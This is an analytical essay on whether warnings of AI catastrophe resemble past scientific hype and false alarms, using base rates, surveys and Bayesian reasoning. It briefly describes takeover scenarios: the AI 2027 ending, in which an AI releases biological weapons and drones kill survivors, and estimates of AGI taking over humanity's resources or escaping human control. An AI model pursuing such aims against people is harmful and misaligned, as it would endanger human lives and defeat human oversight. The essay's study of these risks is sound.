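# How present AI risk claims differ from past scientific hype and false alarms

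## What is being compared

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Skeptics point out that scientists have announced breakthroughs that came to nothing, and that experts and campaigners have predicted disasters that never arrived. They expect the warnings about AI to prove wrong too. Those who take the warnings seriously reply that AI differs from the earlier cases in ways outsiders can check. The products exist and researchers measure what they can do, customers pay large sums for them, years of data show their improvement, and many of the people who research or build the technology are themselves worried.

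The dispute over whether AI will cause a catastrophe intensified in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, telling readers not to worry about that scenario but insisting that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. Later that month the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, where he maintained that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous but agreed that AI has real dangers.

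### Four different claims

Someone who dismisses AI as "hype" may mean that it doesn't work, that it will improve slowly, that it is harmless, or that its investors will lose their money. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

A *capability claim* is that AI systems can do a given thing, now or soon. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) makes one by citing an internal OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A *timing claim* is that much stronger AI will arrive by a given date. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that an AI able to match an AI company's researchers would arrive during 2027 if development continues on its current path.

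A *danger claim* is the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the blogger Alex Wennerberg in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026). An *investment claim* is the claim that money spent on AI will earn an adequate return. A bank that lends for a new data centre is relying on such a claim.

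A prediction can be wrong about when a technology will arrive, or an investor wrong about what its companies are worth, even if the technology eventually works. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* puts their forecast first in its list of exaggerated predictions. It belongs there as a claim about timing, since no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997, but it was right about what computers would be able to do. Similarly, people who bought internet shares at the top of the market in 2000 lost fortunes, although the internet itself worked.

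The claims partly depend on each other. The danger claim requires a capability claim to come true eventually, because a weak system can't wipe anybody out. Investment pays for computing power, which may bring stronger systems sooner. But a very capable system could still be safe, and a dangerous one could bankrupt its investors. People still confuse the claims. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes and rejects a cynical theory that AI companies talk about extinction to sell software, on the reasoning that a system clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. That sales pitch would infer an investment claim from a danger claim, with no evidence for either.

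### Cold fusion, grey goo and the collider

Skeptics often cite three episodes. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a tabletop cell in Utah gave off more heat than chemistry could explain, and they attributed the excess to nuclear fusion. Most laboratories that tried to reproduce "cold fusion" failed, and within months most physicists had given up on it.

The second is molecular nanotechnology. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines, which nobody has built, that would assemble things atom by atom. He warned that self-copying ones might multiply out of control and reduce the living world to "grey goo".

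Another case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN switched on in 2008. A man in Hawaii had sued to stop it, saying that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN answered that physicists had checked and found no danger.

The claims about cold fusion, the collider and grey goo failed in different ways. Cold fusion was a claim about a capability, and its promoters promised cheap energy rather than warning of a danger. The collider worked as designed, and only the claim that it was dangerous was wrong. Grey goo was a predicted danger that depended on a capability that hasn't been developed. Showing that AI systems do what their makers say therefore answers the comparison with cold fusion, but not the comparison with the collider, because nobody doubted that the collider would work.

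### The argument from past alarms

The skeptics' more serious argument rests on how many alarms there have been rather than on any single episode. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, begins after the First World War, when a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In the Second World War, armies hardly used the chemical weapons that had inspired the fear. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, announced that the world was moving toward nuclear war and that he believed nothing could prevent it, but the Cold War ended without one. People then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and Mueller thinks alarmists took up AI because they had nothing else left.

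He does see one unflattering difference. Morgenthau spoke with certainty and lost credibility as the years went by. Someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can say afterwards, if humanity survives, that they were 90 percent right. The complaint has some force, since a person who said 10 percent and a person who said 1 percent would both have expected humanity to survive the decade. For the same reason, its survival wouldn't do much to vindicate the skeptic.

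*Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, published on the website Pessimists Archive, likens Eliezer Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, the zoologist who predicted mass famine in the 1970s. Yudkowsky is the writer whose work did most to start the movement that warns of extinction by AI. The article challenges him to name a date by which he would admit he was wrong if doom hadn't come. That is a fair challenge to anyone who makes a timing claim. Yudkowsky declines to give dates, which protects him from refutation and also means that he has missed no deadline.

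In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, James A. Lewis argues that fear of AI is the latest in a series of mistaken panics. In 1964 the *New Republic* wrote that the world had entered an age of famine. In the early 1970s others thought the planet could not sustain four billion people, and it now holds eight billion. Lewis makes one exception, for global nuclear war, and suggests that fear of such a war, and the films it inspired, taught the public to expect similar catastrophe from every later technology.

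In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, with some modification, can deal with any threats from AI, and that lawmakers are wrong to treat AI as one technology. He sees it as a tool with separate uses in defence, commerce, communications and medicine. His argument is about law, so it could be right even if every past alarm had been sound. It is weakest against the fear at issue, which is of a single system competent in all those fields at once.

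*Will AI Destroy the World?*, by the economist Jeffrey Miron, lists past predictions about technology that partly undermine his argument. The first is a 1946 warning from Einstein's committee of atomic scientists that nuclear weapons would surely destroy civilisation. Most of the others come from people who underestimated a new technology, such as Ken Olsen, who saw no reason for a computer in the home, the astronomer Clifford Stoll on the internet, and Steve Ballmer on the iPhone. Together, the entries suggest that experts make mistakes in both directions when they forecast technology, which is no particular reason to feel reassured about AI.

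### How an apocalypse catches on

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, uses a series of stages to try to explain how intelligent people keep making the same mistake.

Past scientific alarms started with sound arguments about extreme cases. Enough global warming would kill everyone, and so would radioactive cobalt if somebody could spread it over the whole Earth. If coal had run out in the 1860s, industrial society would have stopped. Arguments like these interest intellectuals but not the public.

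Next, some of the intellectuals describe in vivid detail how the disaster could happen within a decade or two. Their assumptions are looser than before, and careful authors acknowledge this and present the scenario only as a model or an illustration. Activists, journalists and novelists then spread the scenario without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the disaster, and then most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the scenario.

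On this account, the error is a jump from "possible in principle" to "soon". Landau-Taylor notes that stories of artificial minds turning on humanity go back at least to a 1920 play, so the modern movement didn't originate the idea, but it gave intellectual authority to the view that such minds are near. He cites a 2020 forecast in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra admitted that she had modelled a relatively unrealistic path because it was simpler to analyse. He also cites *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, which Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones kill the survivors. The project later added a note saying that 2027 had been only its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032. The vivid story came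 first and the caveat later, which closely matches the second stage.

But a forecast can fit the pattern and still be true. Landau-Taylor says each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge on its technical merits, and he accepts that technology grows more destructive over time. He criticizes the claim about timing. The argument that a much more intelligent machine with its own aims could, in principle, be deadly belongs to the first stage, and he usually finds first-stage arguments logically sound within their assumptions. He asks for the missing step, a reason to expect such a machine soon that is more than intuition presented with a graph. Campanella (2024) had already made the same distinction, saying that overconfident predictions are as old as AI research but that there is still good reason to take the risks seriously.

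### Hype, false alarm, averted harm, bubble

It helps to sort past failures by kind before counting them. *Hype* means claims for a technology that go well beyond the evidence, as with cold fusion. A *false alarm* is a warning of serious harm that did not happen and would not have happened even without countermeasures, such as the warning that a particle collider would create a dangerous black hole. An *averted harm* is one that did not happen because people acted on the warning. A *bubble* is a rise in investment and prices beyond what later earnings justify, whether or not the technology works.

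False alarms and averted harms are hard to tell apart without a close look, because in both cases somebody gave a warning and nothing happened. The millennium bug is a familiar example. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would misread the year 2000. Programmers spent over a decade repairing the software, and by the end governments were fairly confident because they knew the repairs worked. When the date passed quietly, the episode became a common example of panic.

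The skeptics' own lists include warnings that people acted on. Landau-Taylor includes the pollution fears of the early 1970s, then explains that rich countries mandated filters, waste treatment and better landfills, and that industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Some of those warnings were wild, but the ones that led to the filters were not false alarms. In an essay on needless fear, Mueller quotes with approval a newspaper's view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. That is a reason for hope about AI, but it assumes that people will act to restrain it.

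The skeptics disagree about nuclear weapons, the case that matters most to the comparison. Lewis thinks the threat was real and that dismantling warheads reduced it. Miron counts the 1946 warning as a failed prediction. Landau-Taylor thinks a nuclear war could kill a hundred million people and civilisation would rebuild. Lewis also lists a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time. Covid-19 killed seven million over three years, by Lewis's figure. The pundit's number was too high, but few people would call the warning a false alarm.

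Sorting these cases properly would require knowing what would have happened if nobody had acted, which nobody observes. Giving every warning the benefit of the doubt isn't safe either, because false alarms can themselves be catastrophic, as Pinker points out in an older essay. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the possibility of Iraqi nuclear weapons was used to justify the 2003 invasion.

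### The reply

As far as anyone can find, people did not think trains or electricity would end the world, although the venture capitalist Sarah Guo once told a conference panel that they did. Victorian doctors worried that the speed and jolting of trains might drive passengers mad. In the late 1880s, New Yorkers wanted the lighting companies to bury their overhead wires, which had killed several people. These were fears of local harm, and the second was quite reasonable. In the collider scare, some people did fear the end of the world, but physicists tried to reassure them.

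Defenders of the AI warnings generalise from such cases, arguing that in past scares either the experts were calm or nobody credible foresaw extinction, whereas experts are among those frightened of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent.

Expert alarm makes the AI case unusual among technology scares, but not unique. It distinguishes AI from the scares over trains, electricity and the collider, but much less from the cases that Mueller and Landau-Taylor rely on. Leo Szilard, who popularised the idea of the cobalt bomb in 1950, was a great nuclear physicist and an insider by any standard. Scientists also built the computer models of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and billions starve. Ehrlich had scientific credentials too,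 though one can argue about whether a zoologist is an expert on harvests. One can also argue about whether predicting the collapse of civilisation is the same as predicting extinction.

Each of the other differences that defenders point to also applies to only some of the four claims. AI's capabilities have been deployed and measured, which answers the comparison with cold fusion. Alexander recalls that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could fail to add one trophy to two, that Pinker doubted larger models would fix such failures, and that GPT-4 then did the sum. This is a good argument against expecting AI to stall, but the claim that a more capable system would turn on people needs separate evidence.

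Revenue shows that customers find the products worth paying for, which supports a capability claim. It only partly supports an investment claim, since a company can sell a great deal and still spend more than it earns. It doesn't show whether the products are dangerous, since harmful products such as cigarettes have also sold very well.

Trend data are relevant to timing, and they are the natural place to look for Landau-Taylor's missing step. But Ehrlich also had accurate, well-documented data on population growth when he forecast famine, and he was wrong about what would follow from that growth.

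The last difference, practitioners' concern, is the only one that bears directly on the claim of danger. Alexander reports that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10 percent or more. How much these beliefs should influence anyone else depends on what the respondents know about machines that nobody has built yet, and skill at building current ones is only part of that knowledge.

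## Choosing the past cases and setting a starting probability

Skeptics who list failed alarms argue that most warnings like those about AI came to nothing, so the warnings about AI probably will too. Forecasters often reason this way. To predict whether a new restaurant will last five years, for example, it helps to start with the share of new restaurants that do, and then consider specifics such as the chef. The earlier restaurants are the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. The *base rate* is the share of those cases that turned out a given way, which here is the share that lasted five years.

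People mostly agree on what counts as a restaurant, but the starting probability for AI risk depends heavily on which past cases are included. People who compile lists of cases often confuse how often warnings about a technology turn out to be right with how often a threat has wiped out humanity. Researchers have tried to count how often warnings are right, and in the fairest sample a bit over half were. No threat has ever wiped out humanity, but that has to be true for anyone to be here to ask the question.

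### The trouble with remembered cases

Scott Alexander criticized the crudest form of the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after someone posted a thread comparing fear of AI to past fears about coffee. In this form, the argument is that people were wrong to worry about coffee, so people who worry about AI must be wrong too. Alexander always replies that people have also worried about things that did happen.

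Alexander then tries to work out what intelligent people could mean by the argument. If it is meant to prove that warnings can fail, it refutes only people who are completely certain of disaster, and few are. If it is meant to remind people of other false panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games, the person making it needs to show that false panics outnumber the dangers people ignored. Alexander lists some of those dangers too, including tobacco, lead in petrol, OxyContin and the tensions before the First World War. He suspects that nobody has done this count and that it may be impossible.

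The coffee story might instead be one small piece of evidence among many. He answers that its strength then depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose someone who argues that Russia will beat Ukraine mentions that Russia has good tanks. If they went looking for Russian advantages, the tanks are almost no evidence, because a war has many aspects and Russia was bound to lead in at least one. If they had picked an aspect at random and found Russia ahead, that would be weak evidence. Similarly, a skeptic who goes looking for a failed warning will always find one, so a story found that way is almost no evidence.

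Alexander notes that people on his own side, who worry about AI risk, also argue from single past cases. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander used to think this was a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. He now has trouble explaining why it is a better argument than dismissing AI risk because past fears about coffee were wrong.

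This defeats the coffee argument. It weakens Mueller's argument less, because he offers a century of alarms, although he too seems to have collected them by looking for ones that failed. The remedy in both cases is a list of alarms chosen without regard to how they turned out, which will include warnings that proved right.

Ozone depletion is the clearest of these cases because the harm had visibly begun before governments acted, so we know the warning was sound. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists had measured the damage over Antarctica by 1985, two years before governments signed the treaty that phased the gases out. The warnings about tobacco and leaded petrol were also right, but people acted late. Doctors objected to lead in petrol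 in the 1920s, yet motorists burned it for another half century, poisoning children. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes a chapter on leaded petrol. In most of the cases it collects, people had warning of a hazard and did too little.

Even the mocked warnings need to be rechecked. The blogger algon33 went through the usual examples and found that many of the pessimists had their facts right. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses did breed revolutions, as kings and queens had feared. In algon33's view, the pessimists misjudged the balance, since the benefits turned out to be larger than the losses.

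This is a fair point about history but a bad rule for scoring. Nearly every warning contains some truth, so a list that gave full marks for it would have almost no false alarms left. Fixing the exact claim before scoring it avoids this problem. Machines did put hand weavers out of work, as predicted, but the claim that they would ruin society was false. By the same standard, if many people lose their jobs to AI but it causes no catastrophe, the danger claim should count as failed, whatever else the people who made it got right.

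### What researchers found when they counted

The sociologist Allan Mazur had already done something close to the count that Alexander thought nobody had done, though only for health hazards. He took 31 warnings, dating from 1948 to 1971, from Edward Lawless's 1977 book about technologies that became public controversies. Lawless chose them because they were controversial, before science had settled many of them, so the sample doesn't much favour true warnings or false alarms. A generation later, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings had been valid and 13 had not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book.

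That is 58 percent, with a margin of error from roughly 41 to 74 percent because there are only 31 cases. Even the low end of that range rules out the idea that alarms about technology are nearly always wrong. The publisher's summary of Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* gives a recent example of each: scientists broadly agree that CFCs destroy ozone, while research does not support the claim that power lines cause a noticeable increase in leukaemia.

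Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings more often proved true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agency or a citizens' group. They also proved true more often when they appeared in isolation than when the press was already full of other scares. Heavy publicity made no difference. None of these signs is reliable in a single case. Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide DDT as a journalist, amid other scares, yet Mazur regards hers as arguably the most important case in the rise of the environmental movement.

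Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner started with the skeptics' own examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency. The agency's editors had earlier invited industry representatives to submit cases of precaution that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms in health and the environment, most of them from a handful of critical books.

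They counted a case as a real "regulatory false positive" only if a regulator had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later science had shown with high confidence, which they defined as 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked first to reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national academies and agencies, and used individual journal articles only where neither existed. Their table sorts the cases as follows.

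| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, ozone depletion |
| Science has not settled it | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin, swine flu |

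The count of four false alarms out of 88 is low in large part because of how "false alarm" is defined. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, but it isn't counted because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. For AI, the relevant kind of false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have happened even if no one had acted. By that definition, most of the 11 unregulated cases might also count, as might an unknown number of the 32 that science has not settled. If all of them did, the total would be 47, a little over half. Regulators also act slowly and under threat of lawsuits, as Hansen and Tickner point out, which weeds out many baseless alarms before regulators act on them.

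The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox went further in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a reply to the journal version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He objected that Hansen and colleagues labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he wrote, they treated a disputed statistical association as a proven cause, and in others they took a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption for the true value. Some entries support him. For example, the list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators still permit.

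The review does show that critics' lists of false alarms included some true ones. Its sample consists of cases that critics picked as good examples of needless alarm, such as the ozone layer, acid rain, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. But because Hansen and Tickner drew their cases from critics' picks, neither 4 in 88 nor 47 in 88 is a base rate for warnings in general. Mazur's smaller sample is the better guide to that rate.

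One of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives shows that a false alarm can still be reasonable. In January 1976, a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, of a flu strain similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million Americans got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign led to some deaths. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight. A danger with a one in five chance of occurring may be worth preparing for, even though the alarm will be false four times out of five.

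### How to score the millennium bug

Cases of averted harm are harder to classify. The warning about the millennium bug was right about the software fault, but people dispute what would have happened if programmers had not fixed it.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which oversaw the American effort, thought the spending had been necessary. Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, called the threat very real and the consequences of inaction too dire to justify doing less. It also recorded that embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, had failed at a significantly lower rate than predicted. A House subcommittee reached a similar verdict on more than $8 billion of federal spending. Computerworld reported in *Congress* (2000) that the subcommittee did not investigate whether any of the money was wasted, but reasoned that the work must have been needed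 because companies had spent heavily too.

The experience of countries that did little is evidence against this. Computerworld's *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* reports that Russia spent next to nothing and had little trouble that night. The market research firm International Data Corporation compared the United States with other countries and estimated that the United States had overspent by as much as $41 billion. The dozen executives and technology managers whom the magazine interviewed disagreed, but they are not the best judges of whether the spending was necessary, since they had just spent heavily themselves.

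Russia is the closest thing to an experiment on Y2K, but it is a poor one because its economy relied far less on computers than the American one, and some of its software came from foreign firms that had already fixed it. Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, also told the Senate that many people overseas had problems and were too embarrassed to talk about them, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Estimates of worldwide spending run from about $300 billion to $500 billion, and Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* found that no government, company or university had gone back to examine whether that money was well spent.

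It makes sense to split the Y2K claim in two. Unrepaired programs would have misread the date, as predicted, so the damage this would have done to payrolls, bills and bank records counts as averted harm. The prediction that failing chips would bring down power grids and much of modern life looks more like a false alarm, given the low failure rate and the Russian case. Where a claim can't be split so neatly, one can run the count twice, once with the averted harms as true warnings and once with them as false, and report both results. People will need a similar rule for AI, because if companies and governments take precautions and no catastrophe follows, there will be much the same argument over whether the precautions prevented one.

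### From no extinctions to a number

None of the warnings in Mazur's sample was about human extinction. The relevant record for extinction consists of threats that people might reasonably have expected to kill everyone but that did not, so the base rate is zero. But zero extinctions from ten threats does not show that the eleventh is harmless. Statisticians have a standard way to estimate a probability from a run of zeros.

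It starts with a *prior*, a statement of what one believes before looking at the record. A common choice is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which statisticians also call the Jeffreys prior. It is a curve spread over every possible value of the risk, from 0 to 1, with most of its weight near the two ends and an average of one half. Updating it is simple. Each extinction adds one to the first number and each survival adds one to the second, and the new estimate is the first number divided by the sum of the two. After *n* threats and no extinctions the curve is Beta(0.5, *n* + 0.5), so the estimate for the next threat is

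0.5 / (*n* + 1).

For 10 past threats that gives about 4.5 percent, and for 100 it gives 0.5 percent. The choice of prior still matters with so few cases. A flat prior, which treats every value of the risk as equally likely, gives 1/(*n* + 2), or 8.3 percent and 1 percent, nearly twice as much.

The choice of *n* matters more. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff did this calculation in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), as part of a wider search for reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across the board. From a timeline of historic inventions, he picked those for which he could construct a story about how they might cause something like extinction. Grouping them into categories gave him an estimate of 4.5 percent, and counting each invention separately gave him 0.5 percent. Those results correspond to about 10 categories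 and about 90 inventions. The history is the same in both cases, so the ninefold difference comes from grouping choices, such as whether to count the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile as three threats or as one.

He also calculated how high the risk could have been without making humanity's survival too surprising. If each of 10 categories of threat had carried a 37 percent chance of extinction, humanity would have had a 1 percent chance of surviving them all. Ten survivals are therefore only weak evidence that the risk was low. They count strongly against a 50 percent risk per threat, but hardly at all against a 2 percent risk.

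Freitas-Groff treats the 4.5 percent as roughly an upper bound. The formula starts at even odds of extinction, far more pessimistic than anyone would be about a typical invention. It also leaves out everything else people know, including that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. His other reference classes include some of that knowledge. These are his fifty-year figures for extinction.

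| Reference class | What he counts | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species appears | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions so far (none), with the prior above | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
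| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chance of extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

Overall, he gets starting probabilities of human extinction from AGI by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Their average is between 0.03 percent and 4 percent, depending only on the averaging method. The few high estimates dominate an ordinary mean, while a geometric mean gives more weight to the low ones. His estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AGI systems would come to control are much higher, averaging 16 to 26 percent.

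The species class raises the total the most, but its estimate depends heavily on judgement, because the same extinctions give very different risks depending on which species are averaged. About half of all large animal species died out after humans reached them, which suggests a 50 percent risk for a species that meets a more intelligent one. But humans are one of eight living great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff can tell, the other seven have not wiped out any species. Averaging across all eight lowers the risk to about 6 percent, and averaging across some 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1 percent.

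### Is there a reference class at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject the table. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a base rate is only as good as the likeness between the past cases and the new one. Past experience is an excellent guide to a coin toss. For car accidents, an insurer's estimate might shift by 20 percent depending on which drivers it looks at, which is good enough for business. Past cases are a much less reliable guide to political events such as a country leaving the euro, though the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock defends using reference classes even there. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI has so little in common with past cases that the method gives no usable number. Nobody can learn from the extinction of megafauna or the industrial revolution whether engineers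 can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it, which is what people are uncertain about.

They make an exception for one extinction risk, asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls as size rises, so they can extend the curve to sizes they have never seen. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI has no such curve. Freitas-Groff tried to make one by fitting statistical distributions to deaths in a database of AI incidents, but he reports that none passed a test of fit.

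A long record of forecasting elections and wars won't reveal whether someone habitually exaggerates tiny risks either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the exact true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would score better.

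Freitas-Groff agrees with much of this criticism. He calls his exercise rough, admits that superhuman AGI is in a real sense unprecedented, and expects people to adjust his numbers. He answers the complaint that each side will pick the class it likes by saying that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That seems right, and it is more than the skeptics' lists offer. Still, the top of his range is over 1,600 times the bottom, which leaves Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint standing, because a range that wide gives a government very little to plan with.

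People who quote Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against AI warnings tend to miss that it also weakens the case from failed alarms. If AI is too unlike anything in the past for animal extinctions to help estimate its risk, then it is also too unlike the population bomb and the next world war for those to help dismiss it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the difficulty is a matter of degree, and that past events still offer qualitative insight. On that view, history gives good reason to reject near-certainty in either direction, but little help in choosing between a risk of 0.1 percent and one of 5 percent.

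### Nobody remembers an extinction

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out another problem with counting survivals, which is that people can only look back on a history in which they survived. Even if every past threat had carried a high risk of killing everyone, the people around to count would still find zero extinctions, so they may be unable to learn anything about the risk from that count. Philosophers call this an "anthropic shadow".

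One commenter disputed this with an example. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times and, if it ever lands heads, paints a blue tile red with some fixed probability. People who end up with a blue tile will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would lead them to expect. They still shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of heads, because a blue tile is also more likely when the coin rarely lands heads, and once they have counted the heads, the tile's colour adds no information about the coin. In the same way, once people know that no past threat killed everyone, their own survival adds no information, so they don't need to adjust the simple estimate. Another commenter replied that someone with a red tile can look at it, whereas the dead can't look at anything. The exchange ended with the first commenter accepting this difference but not seeing why it should change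 the calculation.

If survival could have gone otherwise, ten survivals lower the formula's estimate from 50 percent to 4.5 percent. If survival was guaranteed for anyone able to ask the question, the ten survivals have no effect and the estimate stays at 50 percent. Hardly anyone believes that figure, since it comes from the prior alone, so a person who takes this view needs other evidence. Near misses are the obvious source, because they leave witnesses. Another commenter on the post observes that science has found few if any near misses for asteroids and supervolcanoes, which suggests that those risks are low.

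The puzzle doesn't arise for most of the skeptics' cases, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions, or a war that destroyed European civilisation, would have left plenty of people to write about it. Mueller can therefore treat the absence of such disasters as ordinary evidence, but only about disasters of that size.

### Adjusting the starting number

A base rate describes the average member of a class. People who say that AI is different are claiming that it is not average, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to put a number on that claim. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and the rule is

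odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how often a feature appears with true alarms divided by how often it appears with false ones. If insiders had raised the alarm in 60 percent of true cases and 20 percent of false ones, insider alarm would have a ratio of 3 and would triple the odds. A feature that is equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Mazur found that warnings were equally likely to be valid whether or not sources or journalists pushed them hard, so someone who starts with Mazur's odds of 18 to 13 should keep them after learning that a warning received heavy newspaper coverage.

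For AI, the four features to weigh are measured capability, documented trends, revenue and practitioners' alarm. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Two readers both start at 1 percent, which is within Freitas-Groff's range. A worried reader gives the four features likelihood ratios of 5, 2, 1.5 and 4. Their product is 60, which raises the odds from 1:99 to 60:99, a probability of 38 percent. A doubtful reader gives them ratios of 2, 1.2, 1 and 1.5. Their product is 3.6, which raises the probability to only 3.5 percent. Neither reader makes an extreme judgement about any one feature, but their moderate disagreements over all four multiply into a large gap.

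The worried reader has probably made a mistake, though, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if each feature adds information that the others do not. Capable systems score well, their scores make up the trend line, and customers pay for them because they are capable. Once someone knows that the systems work and keep getting better, learning that they also sell may add little. If capability, trend and revenue are one fact counted three times, only the ratios of 5 and 4 remain. The odds are then 20:99, and the probability falls from 38 percent to 17 percent. The 4 may also be too high, since practitioners may be alarmed largely because they have seen what the systems can do. Cutting it to 2 for that reason lowers the probability to 9 percent.

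The starting point matters even more than the double counting.

| Starting probability | Worried reader (×60) | Worried reader without the overlap (×20) | Doubtful reader (×3.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 17% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 6 | 92% | 80% | 42% |

Even the doubtful reader ends up above 40 percent with Freitas-Groff's highest prior, and even the worried reader stays under 1 percent with his lowest. People who argue about whether practitioners' alarm deserves a factor of 2 or 4 may be disagreeing mainly about the starting probability.

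Using a feature both to choose the reference class and to adjust the result counts it twice. Freitas-Groff's threatening inventions all came from a list of things that people had invented. Anyone who takes the starting probability from that class has already allowed for the fact that AI works, and should give that fact a ratio close to 1. If the class also included grey goo and other machines that nobody built, the same fact would deserve a much higher ratio.

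The ratios also depend on the claim. Working products that outsiders can test justify a high ratio for a capability claim but a much lower one for a danger claim. Revenue should get a ratio near 1 for the danger claim. It is therefore a mistake to choose a ratio of 5 with capability in mind and then multiply the odds of extinction by it.

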